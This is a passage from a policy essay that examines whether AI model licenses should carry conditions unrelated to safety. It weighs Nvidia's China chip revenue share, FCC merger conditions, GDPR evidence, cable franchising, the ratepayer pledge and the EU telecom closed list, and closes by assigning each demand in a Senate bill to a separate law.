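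The revenue share is an unrelated condition because a payment to the treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory. The way the two sides set the share supports this, since they bargained over the percentage while the H200 stayed equally powerful. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports the account that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, gave lawmakers on December 1. Trump opened at 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and they settled on 25%.

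The form of payment was also legally awkward. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export law forbids charging a fee to consider a license application. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia routed the chips through the United States, where the government could collect the 25% as a tariff.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected in 2025 that "we shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue". A defender can answer that the sales were acceptable anyway, because American companies do better to compete for Chinese customers than to leave them to Chinese chipmakers, and that the payment is a bonus for taxpayers. Huang told lawmakers that the market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year.

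That answer would be convincing if the government had first published a finding that the chips were safe to sell and then discussed money. Because it negotiated the permission and the price together, outsiders can't tell whether the H20 was never very dangerous, the government accepted a real danger in return for revenue, or it was making a concession in wider trade talks with Beijing. The department's later approvals don't help much. In November 2026 a House committee released files showing that the department had licensed the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms. The committee said the buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. Five months earlier, the department had cited Chinese military intelligence as a reason to keep Fable from all foreigners. Chips and hacking models pose different dangers, so the two decisions might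 be consistent, but the department would have to explain how.

The arrangement has raised little money by the standards of the federal budget. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in a single quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). A 25% share of that would be $600 million. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, which put the future of the licensing deal in doubt (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). The company has left Chinese data-center sales out of its revenue forecast. Trump has talked about taking a government stake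 in Nvidia.

Chip export licenses are only partly comparable to AI licenses because different people rely on them. Nobody buys a chip because an export license certifies its safety, so a doubtful license mainly misleads members of Congress and allied governments. Hospitals, banks and ordinary users would also rely on a license to release a model, and they have fewer ways to find out how the decision was really made.

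### Diversity programs and telecom mergers

Telecom mergers are a case where the condition was explicit and political. When companies that hold communications licenses merge, the FCC must decide whether transferring the licenses serves the public interest. In March 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, urged any company seeking FCC approval to end diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs that he considered discriminatory.

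Several companies promised to end or forgo DEI programs shortly before the FCC approved their deals. Verizon wrote to Carr on May 15 that it was ending its DEI programs, and the FCC approved its $20 billion purchase of the internet provider Frontier the next day. T-Mobile made a similar promise in July, and within days the FCC cleared its purchase of most of UScellular's wireless business. Skydance, which was buying the media company Paramount, promised to have no DEI programs and to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at Paramount's CBS network. The FCC approved that deal two to one two days later.

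The timing doesn't show that the FCC would have blocked the mergers otherwise. Verizon's application had been pending for months and may have been ready for approval. But a Frontier customer who wants to know whether officials thought the merger would raise prices now has to wonder whether they approved it because of the letter. The same doubt makes the insurer in the earlier example raise its prices.

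Carr's supporters can reasonably reply that ending a diversity program serves the public interest if the program discriminates. Employment discrimination is illegal, and the FCC has long had the fair-hiring rules for broadcasters that came up in *NAACP v. FPC*. Supporters can also point out that the FCC used mergers to promote other goals long before Carr. When Comcast bought control of NBCUniversal in 2011, its commitments included cheap internet service for poor families and new channels owned by African American and Hispanic groups.

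This history weakens the charge that Carr invented the practice, but it also shows that the rules are unstable. A company that expanded its diversity efforts to please one FCC could find them a liability under the next. Supporters of union-labor conditions on AI licenses should expect the same reversal. Skydance's promise about bias is the most worrying precedent for AI, because models constantly answer political questions and a government could ask for an ombudsman to oversee those answers too.

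The FCC has a broader mandate than an AI safety regulator would need. When it blocks a merger, both companies stay in business. An AI developer loses much more if it refuses a political demand and can't release its model as a result.

### Whether a narrow regulator can keep public support

Supporters of wider conditions can argue that a regulator's credibility depends on more than accurate verdicts. Even if it tests models well, people near data centers who lose jobs and pay more for electricity may come to see it as working for the industry. The University of Pennsylvania survey already found growing opposition to local data centers. The Center for American Progress, which wants strong rules for the most advanced models, warns that such rules won't by themselves end the public's distrust of AI, which increasingly shows up as anger at data centers.

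The danger is real, because a legislature can abolish an agency that voters dislike or cut its funding. In the earlier example, the safety-only regulator stops nine unsafe systems for every 100 applications, and the one that trades approvals for commitments stops six. If popular commitments let the second regulator survive more than one and a half times as long, it would stop more unsafe systems in total. The ownership rule looks even better on this measure, since the regulator that enforces it stops all nine. But the rule harms the developers and users of 17 safe systems and makes refusals harder to interpret.

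But the survey measured opposition to data centers, so it can't show that people would trust a model regulator more if it also handled power bills. Someone angry about an electricity bill may not care which office lowers it. Adding such goals to licensing could also reduce trust. If a licensed model caused a disaster after its developer had won approval by promising jobs, the public would probably blame the promise, even if the testers had made a mistake.

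## Whether bundling protects established firms

Critics argue that bundling entrenches established firms, giving them a lasting advantage over smaller or newer ones. Meeting a condition often costs about as much for a small company as for a large one, so it takes a larger share of the small company's income. Some small companies then stay out of the market or sell to a larger one, and the companies that remain face less competition and can charge more.

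The first step holds for only some conditions. Suppose one developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and another has $600 million, just above the $500 million threshold in New York's RAISE Act. Officials who want job training in poor regions could make each developer run a training center costing $30 million a year, or they could fund the centers by charging each developer a share of its revenue.

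| Form of the condition | Cost to the $50 billion developer | Cost to the $600 million developer |
|---|---|---|
| A training center | $30 million (0.06% of revenue) | $30 million (5%) |
| 0.1% of all revenue | $50 million (0.1%) | $0.6 million (0.1%) |
| 0.1% of revenue above $500 million | $49.5 million (0.1%) | $0.1 million (0.02%) |

If the smaller developer has a profit margin of 10%, the training center would cost it half its profit. A charge of 0.12% on all revenue would raise the same total from the two companies but take only about 1% of the smaller one's profit, so the burden on smaller firms depends on a condition's form as well as its aim.

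A longer review costs a large developer more in lost sales than it costs a startup, but it can put the startup out of business. A startup that spends $20 million a month and has $120 million in the bank can last six months without new funding. Two extra months of review would use up a third of that time.

### Why a large company may welcome a burden

Under the theory of raising rivals' costs, a company can gain from a burden that it also bears. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market. Raising rivals' costs requires no period of losses, and it works even if every rival survives, because a rival with higher costs sells less.

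Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. A burden adds F to the small firms' cost of producing one more unit and L to the dominant firm's average cost. The small firms cut back and the price rises. The dominant firm is better off if

F / (1 + e / ((1 − m)s)) > L

Here m is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by e% and the small firms expand by s%. The left side is how far the price can rise without the dominant firm losing any sales.

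Suppose a condition adds $10 a year to small developers' cost of serving each customer and $1 to the leader's. If the leader has 60% of the market, e is 1 and s is 2, the price can rise by $4.44, so the leader gains about $3.44 per customer. If the leader has 90% of the market, the price can rise by only $1.67 and the gain shrinks to $0.67, so a leader whose small rivals hold little of the market has little to gain by burdening them.

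*Raising rivals fixed costs* notes that the formula covers only burdens that grow with output. A training center doesn't add to the cost of serving another customer, so it wouldn't raise prices if every developer stayed in business. It would help the leader only by driving a competitor out or keeping one from entering, as South Africa's ownership rule has kept Starlink from competing with established operators.

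In Salop and Scheffman's labor example, an industry-wide wage contract in American coal mining raised costs less for large mines than for small ones, because large mines used more machinery. A small operator also accused the miners' union and the large mines of persuading the Labor Secretary to set a high minimum wage for coal sold to the government. A jury sided with the small operator, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the judgment in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). According to *Lewis v. Pennington* (1966), the jury instructions were wrong because companies and unions may lawfully ask officials for such a rule even if they hope it will ruin competitors. American antitrust law would therefore be unlikely to stop an AI company from lobbying for a licensing condition that hurts its rivals.

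Some critics suspect AI companies of similar motives. Lyons (2026) writes in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that economists were less surprised than most people when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, because OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than startups can. Lyons doesn't doubt that Altman's worries about safety are sincere. Altman's proposal concerned safety standards and applied only above a certain scale of capability, which would have spared most startups. No leading AI company is publicly known to have sought an unrelated condition in order to burden its rivals. The reported idea of giving the government 5% of each AI company would at least take the same share from all of them.

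### What licensing does by itself

Licensing may favor large companies even if officials attach no unrelated conditions, and most studies don't separate the effect of licensing from the effect of such conditions. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, and a study that found makers of novel high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established firms. Both findings fit the argument that licensing protects established firms, but the drug figure includes years of research that a company would have to pay for even without a regulator.

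Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, writes in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024) that radio licenses enriched established companies, which then used their economic power to weaken their public duties. This is a useful warning about lobbying, although an AI license would not be exclusive the way a radio license can be.

### Data protection in the European Union

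The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, is the best-studied case of a costly new rule for technology companies. It limits how businesses use the personal data of people in the EU, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. It requires no license and its duties serve its own goal of data protection, so it is mainly evidence of what complying with regulation costs.

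In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. They visited more than 27,000 sites repeatedly during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. The table shows changes relative to levels before the law took effect.

| | One week after | End of 2018 |
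|---|---|---|
| Use of all suppliers | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all suppliers | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Google and Facebook gained the most. Requests for users' consent didn't explain the change, so it came from the websites' own choices. Websites may have kept the largest suppliers because those suppliers had better products or because they seemed legally safer. Choosing suppliers for legal safety would entrench large firms in a different way than high fixed costs do, and it could matter for AI. A bank may buy from a large developer because it fears that a small one will lose its license over a missed hiring target, even if the small one can afford to comply.

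The short-run result is fairly secure, since three-quarters of the drop in supplier use came within two days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret. Websites may have found that they could comply and still use small suppliers, or they may have stopped worrying about enforcement because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Supplier use had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group of unaffected websites.

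*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before GDPR, and 600,000 disappeared in a single quarter around the time it took effect. The apps in this wave of exits had only about 3.3% of total usage, so their departure by itself did little to reduce competition.

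The 47.2% fall in new apps is more worrying. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations also fell, by 40%. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages weak-looking projects also discourages some future successes. It is also hard to predict which AI companies will succeed. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

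It is uncertain how much of this the GDPR caused. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. The law also covers foreign companies with EU users, so Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. They argue that the timing of Google's purges of its store doesn't explain the exits, and entry to Apple's store also fell by half. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had held back a finished app.

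Some of the app exits were a benefit of the law. Among apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to location or contacts, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. Weighted by usage, the share of new apps requesting sensitive data fell from 57% to 47%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* (2022). An unrelated condition on an AI license would lack this benefit, because the developers that couldn't afford a training center would not tend to be the ones with dangerous models.

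Other studies of the GDPR are more mixed. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of earlier research, concludes that smaller firms are increasingly disadvantaged, but it relies partly on the 17% rise in concentration that had disappeared by the end of 2018. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no visible effect on the distribution of trackers in mobile apps, where the tracker market was already concentrated. Some small, specialized tracking companies had fairly large shares, possibly because regulators and the public gave them less attention. If so, weak enforcement can give small firms an advantage over large ones, though it leaves users' privacy less protected.

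Regulation can also create openings for new companies. Before the GDPR, more than 40% of the websites in GDPR countries that had a consent management tool used Iubenda's, according to *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024). After the law took effect, OneTrust and Cookiebot quickly eroded Iubenda's lead. AI licensing could create similar business for firms that do testing or sell compliance software, though this would do little to help a startup that wanted to build models.

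### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops are a closer comparison in one way, because a company needs approval before it can sell the seed. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed the largest seed and pesticide companies for their trade association, CropLife International. A new trait, such as resistance to an insect, cost $136 million on average and took about 13 years to reach the market. Regulatory tests and approvals accounted for $35.1 million, or about a quarter. In 2022 a similar survey by AgbioInvestor found a total cost of $115 million over 16.5 years, including $43.2 million for regulation.

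The companies had reason to report high figures because their association campaigns for lighter rules. The figures also cover approvals in several countries, so no single regulator imposed the whole cost. Still, $35 million is a serious obstacle for a university or startup, which may sell its invention to a large company instead.

The industry has consolidated over the same period. Six companies led it until Dow merged with DuPont in 2017 and Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, which left four. Approval costs don't explain those mergers well, because Monsanto, which Bayer bought for $63 billion, could easily pay for approvals. Companies also merged to combine patented traits with good seed varieties and pesticides, and seed companies had been buying each other since before the first modified crops. Approval costs better explain why so few small developers bring a crop to market alone, though there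 are exceptions, such as the virus-resistant papaya that public researchers developed for Hawaii's farmers in the 1990s.

In 2015 Argentina began exempting many gene-edited crops from its procedure for genetically modified ones. Whelan, Gutti and Lema (2020) found in *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* that local companies and public institutions were much more prominent among developers of gene-edited products than among developers of earlier modified crops. Lighter rules probably helped, but gene editing is also a cheaper technique.

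Most of this evidence concerns the cost of safety approval. A rare example of an added condition involves a drought-tolerant wheat from the Argentine company Bioceres. Argentina approved the wheat in October 2020, but Bioceres couldn't sell it until Brazil, the main buyer of Argentine wheat, agreed to accept it. Brazil approved flour from the wheat in November 2021, and Argentina allowed sales in May 2022. The condition protected exporters without making the wheat safer, and it contributed to a 19-month wait. Bayer would have had to wait just as long, but it had many other products to sell in the meantime.

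### Local demands on cable companies

American cable television comes closest to isolating the effect of added conditions. A cable company needs a franchise, a local license to provide service. New companies used to negotiate one with each town, and many towns demanded a lot. In *Implementation of Section 621(a)(1) of the Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984* (Federal Register, 2007), the FCC found that unreasonable demands delayed new companies and sometimes blocked their plans. It ruled that towns could not refuse a franchise over services other than cable. It also counted the cost of certain extra demands toward the legal limit on franchise fees of 5% of revenue.

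The FCC also overrode some local "level-playing-field" rules, which require a newcomer to accept terms like those of the established company. Equal terms can burden a newcomer much more, because it has fewer customers over whom to spread the same expense. Suppose a town requires each company to wire all 100,000 homes, at a cost of $1,000 per home. An established company with 60,000 customers would spend about $1,670 per customer, while a newcomer with 20,000 would spend $5,000.

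Between 2005 and 2008, 19 states replaced locally negotiated cable franchises with a statewide franchise on standard terms. Companies still needed a license, but towns could no longer demand as much in return. *Barriers to Entry and Competitive Behavior* (Bagchi and Sivadasan, 2017) compares these states with the others before and after the change. Entry rose by about 11.6% relative to the other states. The price of basic service fell by 5.5% to 6.8%, but the price of the more popular "expanded basic" service showed no significant change on average. Basic prices fell even where no new company entered, which suggests that established companies cut prices because they feared one would.

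This is good evidence that added local demands can protect an established company, and cable companies lobbied hard to delay the reforms. But the reforms also removed the negotiations, which would have taken time even if towns had asked for nothing extra. Much of the new competition came from the telephone companies Verizon and AT&T, so the old system had mainly protected local monopolies from other very large companies. A burdensome condition on AI licenses might likewise protect today's leading AI companies more from a rich company in another industry than from a startup.

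Brito and Ellig (2006) estimate in *Video Killed the Franchise Star* that consumers paid an extra $8.4 billion a year because of franchise regulation. That figure covers the whole franchise system, and some of the money paid for things that towns wanted. Free Press' *FCC Cuts Out Local Communities in Video Franchising Order* quotes critics who said rules requiring companies to wire a whole area were essential to protect vulnerable residents. Without such a rule, a newcomer could choose to serve only the wealthiest neighborhoods.

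### Reasons to expect less entrenchment in AI

The RAISE Act's threshold already spares developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and a licensing law could use the same figure to exempt small firms from unrelated conditions. But a threshold can discourage growth. A developer with $490 million in revenue and a 20% profit margin earns $98 million. If it crossed the threshold and had to run a $30 million training center, it would need about $640 million in revenue to earn the same profit. It might prefer to stay small or to sell itself to a company that already runs a center. Charging only for revenue above the threshold, as in the last row of the first table, would avoid this sudden jump in costs.

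Exempting small companies from safety requirements is riskier than exempting them from unrelated ones, because a company with few customers can build a dangerous model. Guha and colleagues criticize a 2023 Senate bill on these grounds, since it would have licensed only companies with large user bases and sales. A legislature could set separate thresholds for the two kinds of requirement, so that a small developer would have to have its model tested but would be exempt from the training center requirement.

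A second reason is that the cost of building the most advanced models already excludes nearly everyone. The FRONTIER Act's spending test for large developers is $1 billion over three years. For a developer that barely meets it, a condition costing $30 million a year would add 9% to its spending. Chips and researchers are a far bigger obstacle. However, five such conditions would add 45%, and when only a handful of companies can build these models, losing even one weakens competition considerably.

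Some licensing conditions cost the leading developers most. Examples are a requirement to pay a share of revenue and a requirement to buy clean power for every data center, since the leaders use the most electricity. But the clean-power requirement could also burden small developers if it is worded to cover rented computers. A small developer that rents its computing power doesn't control where the electricity comes from, so it would need a commitment from a cloud company such as Google, which sells competing models and could charge extra for its cooperation.

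People who care mainly about safety may not mind some entrenchment, because a regulator can inspect five developers more closely than 50. But a government that relies on five companies for its own AI systems will find it harder to refuse any of them. Guha and colleagues also warn that concentrated market power could worsen other harms from AI.

### Developers that give their models away

Open-weight developers let anyone download their models' weights, and some earn nothing from the models. To pay for a $30 million training center, a university would have to take money from research or find a donor. A charge on revenue would cost the university little or nothing, but officials would have to decide which revenue counts. Meta gives some models away and earns its money mostly from advertising. It would pay almost nothing under a charge on income from the models, while a charge on all its revenue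 would fall mostly on an unrelated business.

Developers of open-weight models can't meet some conditions however much they spend. They can't collect a share of revenue from everyone who runs a downloaded copy, or promise that every copy will use clean electricity. The government could exempt open-weight models from the unrelated conditions and still test them for safety. But that exemption, like the EU's lighter rules for open models, would reward developers for publishing weights, and officials can't recall weights once they are published.

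The effects would spread to companies that build on free models. Wheeler describes a large group of small AI businesses that use these models because they are cheap and good enough. If a condition kept a free model from being released and 1,000 of these businesses each had to pay a large developer $50,000 a year instead, the large developers would gain $50 million in annual revenue. The small businesses would also depend more on them, much as small Chinese developers already rely on models that larger companies have filed.

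If a free model were withdrawn, another might replace it, perhaps one without a license. Wheeler compares unlicensed AI with pirate radio and recalls that the FCC once shut down a station made up of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Hobbyists might use an unlicensed model, but a small business that sells software to hospitals would probably have to pay a licensed developer.

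## Separate instruments and limits on conditions

Many of the costs of bundling come from attaching a goal to a license, not from the goal itself. For instance, Congress could pay for job training with a tax on AI companies' profits. A university that gives its model away would owe no tax, and no safety review would take longer.

The classic argument for giving each goal its own policy comes from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. Under his rule, a government needs at least as many independent instruments, meaning policies it can adjust separately, as it has fixed targets.

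Suppose officials want to prevent ten accidents a year and cut carbon emissions by 8,000 tons, and they can adjust only the length of the safety review. Each month of review prevents two accidents and cuts emissions by 1,000 tons, because developers train fewer models. A five-month review prevents the ten accidents but cuts only 5,000 tons. An eight-month review meets the carbon target but lasts three months longer than the accident target requires. If a carbon tax cut another 1,000 tons for every $10 charged per ton, the government could keep the five-month review, set the tax at $30 per ton and meet both targets.

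Under the rule, one instrument can still serve two goals in some cases. If the climate target had been 5,000 tons, the five-month review would have been enough for both goals. A tax on burning coal reduces both soot and carbon emissions because they come from the same source.

The principle that each policy goal needs its own instrument doesn't settle the case against bundling. A license that requires a safety test and a wind farm already contains two instruments, since officials can demand a stricter test without demanding a larger wind farm. But both conditions carry the same penalty, denial of the license, so officials can punish a developer for not building the wind farm only by keeping a safe model off the market. A licensing law could let them impose a fine instead, but then the wind-farm rule would work just as well without the license.

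Tinbergen's rule also assumes that the government can enact the other instruments. Congress has never passed a carbon tax, and someone who expects it never will could reasonably prefer a clumsy climate condition to none. Doubt that separate instruments can be enacted also motivates the coalition argument for bundling, and that doubt is stronger for some goals than for others.

### An instrument for each goal

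| Goal | Separate instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower carbon emissions | Carbon price | Little support in Congress |
| No rise in household electricity bills | Utility tariff for very large customers | Shared grid costs are hard to divide |
| Less noise and water use | Siting permit | Companies can move to a laxer county |
| Better wages | Labor law | Needs inspectors |
| A public share of AI profits | Tax | Companies can shift profits abroad |
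| Local industry | Procurement or subsidies | Costs public money |

A data center that uses a million megawatt-hours of gas-fired power a year causes roughly 400,000 tons of carbon dioxide emissions. A carbon price of $50 a ton would add about $20 million a year to its power costs. The owner could save half of that by halving the emissions in the cheapest way available. A steel mill would face the same carbon price. By contrast, a developer that has promised officials one wind farm has no reason to do more once the turbines are running.

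A utility tariff is a schedule of prices and terms that a regulator approves for a class of customers. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reports that dozens of state legislatures or utility commissions have moved to make data centers pay for their power, including new plants and grid upgrades. Dividing shared costs is the hard part. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) reports that local upgrades are fairly easy to trace to one data center, but that it is harder to tell who benefits from regional ones. A new transmission line, for example, might serve both a data center and two million homes.

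Labor law and taxes can help workers whom a license would miss, such as translators who lose work to a model released years ago. A government can support local industry with its own spending. The AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation* recommends that local governments attach binding conditions to the AI they buy and that Congress do the same for federal investment in AI companies.

However, the institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AI regulation goes "hand in hand" with data-center regulation, because a well-run data center could still serve harmful technology. That is a good reason to have both kinds of rules, but it doesn't require a model's approval to depend on the wages a data center pays.

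### The ratepayer pledge

On March 4, 2026, seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted a pledge at the White House to protect households from the cost of powering data centers, though no license depended on their acceptance. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) commits them to "build, bring, or buy" new power for their data centers, pay for the grid upgrades needed to deliver it, and keep paying even if they don't use the power. They also promised to hire and train local workers and, whenever possible, to share backup generators during shortages.

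Even the tech companies' pledge to supply power for their own data centers mixed goals, because it included local hiring, which doesn't lower electricity bills. The pledge does leave out climate policy. McDermott's *7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers*, a law firm's analysis, notes that it doesn't specify the type of generation, so a company can keep its promise by burning gas.

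In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), signatory companies "guarantee" that their data centers' energy needs will not raise household electricity costs. The text sets no penalty and requires no reporting. By late July at least 187 companies and 23 governors had signed, but the governors promised only to act "to the greatest extent possible" in their positions, according to the White House addendum. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, concluded that the pledge "has no real teeth".

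Some evidence suggests that companies are paying. The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) lists an agreement under which Meta covers all the costs of connecting its Louisiana data center. It also lists a 900-megawatt campus in Texas that the developer Crusoe powers with its own gas plant and batteries. But Louisiana regulators approved the power plants for Meta's site in August 2025, before the pledge. Connection costs are also only part of what a large data center can add to other customers' bills.

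Outsiders can't easily check the rest. One company described the prices in its utility contracts as confidential, though regulators can review them, in a reply to senators that Senator Warren's office published. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's electricity law initiative, told CNN that utilities and data centers often sign secret contracts instead of going through a public rate case. Household bills aren't a conclusive check either, because they also depend on fuel prices and storm damage.

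Shared grid costs are the main point of dispute. In October three Democratic senators published the results of a nearly yearlong inquiry. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Pledges Leave Grid-Cost Dispute Unresolved* (2026), companies accepted paying for equipment dedicated to their own sites but opposed rules that would make them cover the full cost of wider upgrades. The senators are critics of the industry, but a consumer advocate in California made a similar complaint to Boak and Daly in July, saying that signatories of the pledge were opposing state legislation to enforce it. Some companies have evidently kept parts of the pledge at some sites, but nobody has shown that the guarantee to households has held.

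The promise has since moved toward law. In September the House passed a bill on data centers' grid costs by 417 votes to 3 (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). Senator Martin Heinrich blocked it because he thought it didn't go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). He also helped write a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed that bill by 62 to 33 in November, and Congress had approved it by December 1 (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*).

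The Senate's version would direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites an estimate from Heinrich's office that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, some $35 billion more than under current policy. The estimate comes from a sponsor and may not count voluntary payments. If it is even roughly right, the pledge let companies decide whether to pay a great deal of money.

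A voluntary promise can also make a later rule easier to write. In August, PJM, the grid operator for 13 states, proposed cutting power first to large new customers that bring no generating capacity of their own. PJM noted that companies that had signed the pledge had to waive compensation for those cuts (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*).

Congress did all this without licensing any AI models. But electricity already had regulators, meters and a price, and voters could see their own bills. A plan to share AI companies' wealth has none of these advantages.

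### Europe's closed list for telecoms

Even if a legislature creates separate instruments, its licensing office may still add its own demands. The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 EU directive, limits this in telecoms. Its Annex I lists the only conditions that member states may attach to an authorization to run a network or service, or to a right to use radio spectrum or phone numbers. The conditions must also be proportionate, transparent and the same for everyone in the same position.

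The list permits conditions on network security, radio interference, emergency warnings, lawful interception, privacy and consumer protection. For spectrum, it adds coverage, quality of service, fees and efficient use. It contains nothing like South Africa's 30% ownership rule, Indonesia's local-content score or a ban on diversity programs. A general authorization also cannot repeat duties that companies already have under other national laws, so a country that wants higher wages in telecoms has to use its labor law. Most companies need only notify the regulator before they start, so officials have few chances to demand concessions in exchange for approval.

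The list has worked well against attempts to raise money through licensing. In 2003, under an earlier directive with similar limits, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not charge companies a share of their turnover simply for holding a telecoms license. In 2013 the court let France keep a tax on telecoms companies' revenue that the government had introduced when it cut advertising on public television. France did not charge the tax in return for authorization, so the limits on license charges did not apply. A government can therefore still raise the money, but only openly, as a tax.

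The list does less to limit conditions that applicants offer themselves. One item allows a spectrum license to include commitments the applicant made while competing for it, and a company eager to win might volunteer something it would never have accepted as a demand. The Code also leaves public security to national governments, several of which have restricted equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

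A list of permitted conditions also cannot prevent political pressure over the subjects on it. In 2024 a court in Cologne ruled that Germany's regulator had acted unlawfully in setting the rules for a 2019 spectrum auction, partly because the transport ministry had pressed it over how far network owners had to open their networks to smaller providers.

A closed list would work less well for AI than for telecoms, because AI hazards change faster. The EU revised its telecoms list in 2009 and 2018, and each change required new legislation. A list written for AI in 2023 might have included biological weapons and loss of control but omitted cyberattacks. Officials reviewing Mythos in 2026 would then have had no power to require protection against cyberattacks, its most obvious danger.

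A legislature could reduce this risk by listing broad hazards instead of particular tests. It could also let the regulator impose an unlisted safety condition for six months, provided the regulator publishes its evidence. The condition would then lapse unless the legislature adopted it. Both options give the regulator back some of the discretion that the list was supposed to remove.

### Other limits on officials

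A written nexus requirement would make officials explain how each condition reduces the hazard, much as American courts already require for building permits. Officials can still come up with a plausible safety rationale for an unrelated condition, such as claiming that hiring union electricians prevents power failures. They may also struggle to justify a sensible precaution while the evidence is thin.

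Publishing the reasons for a decision lets a hospital tell whether a license was refused over ownership or safety. But a full account of a model's flaws could help attackers, so officials would have to keep some of it secret, and they could hide an embarrassing bargain in the secret part. A judge or a legislative committee with security clearance could read that part. The law should also require a record of meetings and phone calls, since an informal demand won't appear in the reasons.

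Court review makes the other limits enforceable. Applicants seldom sue once they have a license, so the law could let rivals and public-interest groups challenge a condition, much as the business group Sakeliga has done over ICASA's ownership rule. But rivals might sue just to cause trouble, and even a well-founded case could last longer than a model's lead over its competitors.

A deadline only partly reduces what officials can extract. In the earlier bargaining example, a developer facing a 60-day argument and a one-in-ten risk of refusal would accept up to $500 million in extra costs. If a deadline cut the argument to 15 days, the figure would fall to $275 million, because $200 million of it comes from the risk of refusal, which the deadline doesn't change. The law also has to settle what happens when officials miss the deadline, since automatic approval could allow the release of a dangerous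 model and automatic refusal would reward officials for stalling.

Deadlines can also make reviewers hurry. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the U.S. Food and Drug Administration approved shortly before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The agency disputed their data.

Expiry dates keep conditions from lasting forever. Most of Comcast's commitments from its 2011 purchase of NBCUniversal ended after seven years. But a company can delay spending until the expiry date is near, and each renewal gives officials another chance to bargain. A safety condition may still be needed when its term ends, so it should end only after a review.

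The best way to protect the safety verdict is to have a separate body reach it first. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency assesses whether a drug is safe and effective, and each country negotiates the price afterwards. Patients therefore know that the agency's recommendation didn't depend on a discount from the manufacturer. But patients in many countries wait more than a year after approval to get the drug. If an AI model had to wait for a second office to negotiate over jobs, its developer would face the same pressure as before. Separate decisions protect developers from that pressure only if they can release the model as soon as the safety body approves it.

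### Taking S. 4214 apart

Congress could address each demand in Senator Sanders' bill through the kind of law that suits it, rather than halting data-center construction until all the demands are met.

| Demand | Where it would go | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI products are safe and don't threaten humanity's future | Safety approval | No release |
| AI products work | Consumer law | Refunds and fines |
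| AI products respect privacy and civil rights | Privacy and discrimination law | Fines and damages |
| Policies prevent job losses | Labor law and unemployment insurance | Fines for employers |
| The public shares in AI wealth | Tax law | Back taxes and penalties |
| Consumers' utility bills don't rise | Utility tariff | No grid connection |
| No harm to the climate | Carbon price | A higher bill |
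| No local environmental harm | Data-center permit | No construction |
| Communities can reject a site | Data-center permit | No construction |
| No government subsidies | Budget and tax law | Repayment |
| Union jobs and prevailing wages | Labor law | Back pay and fines |

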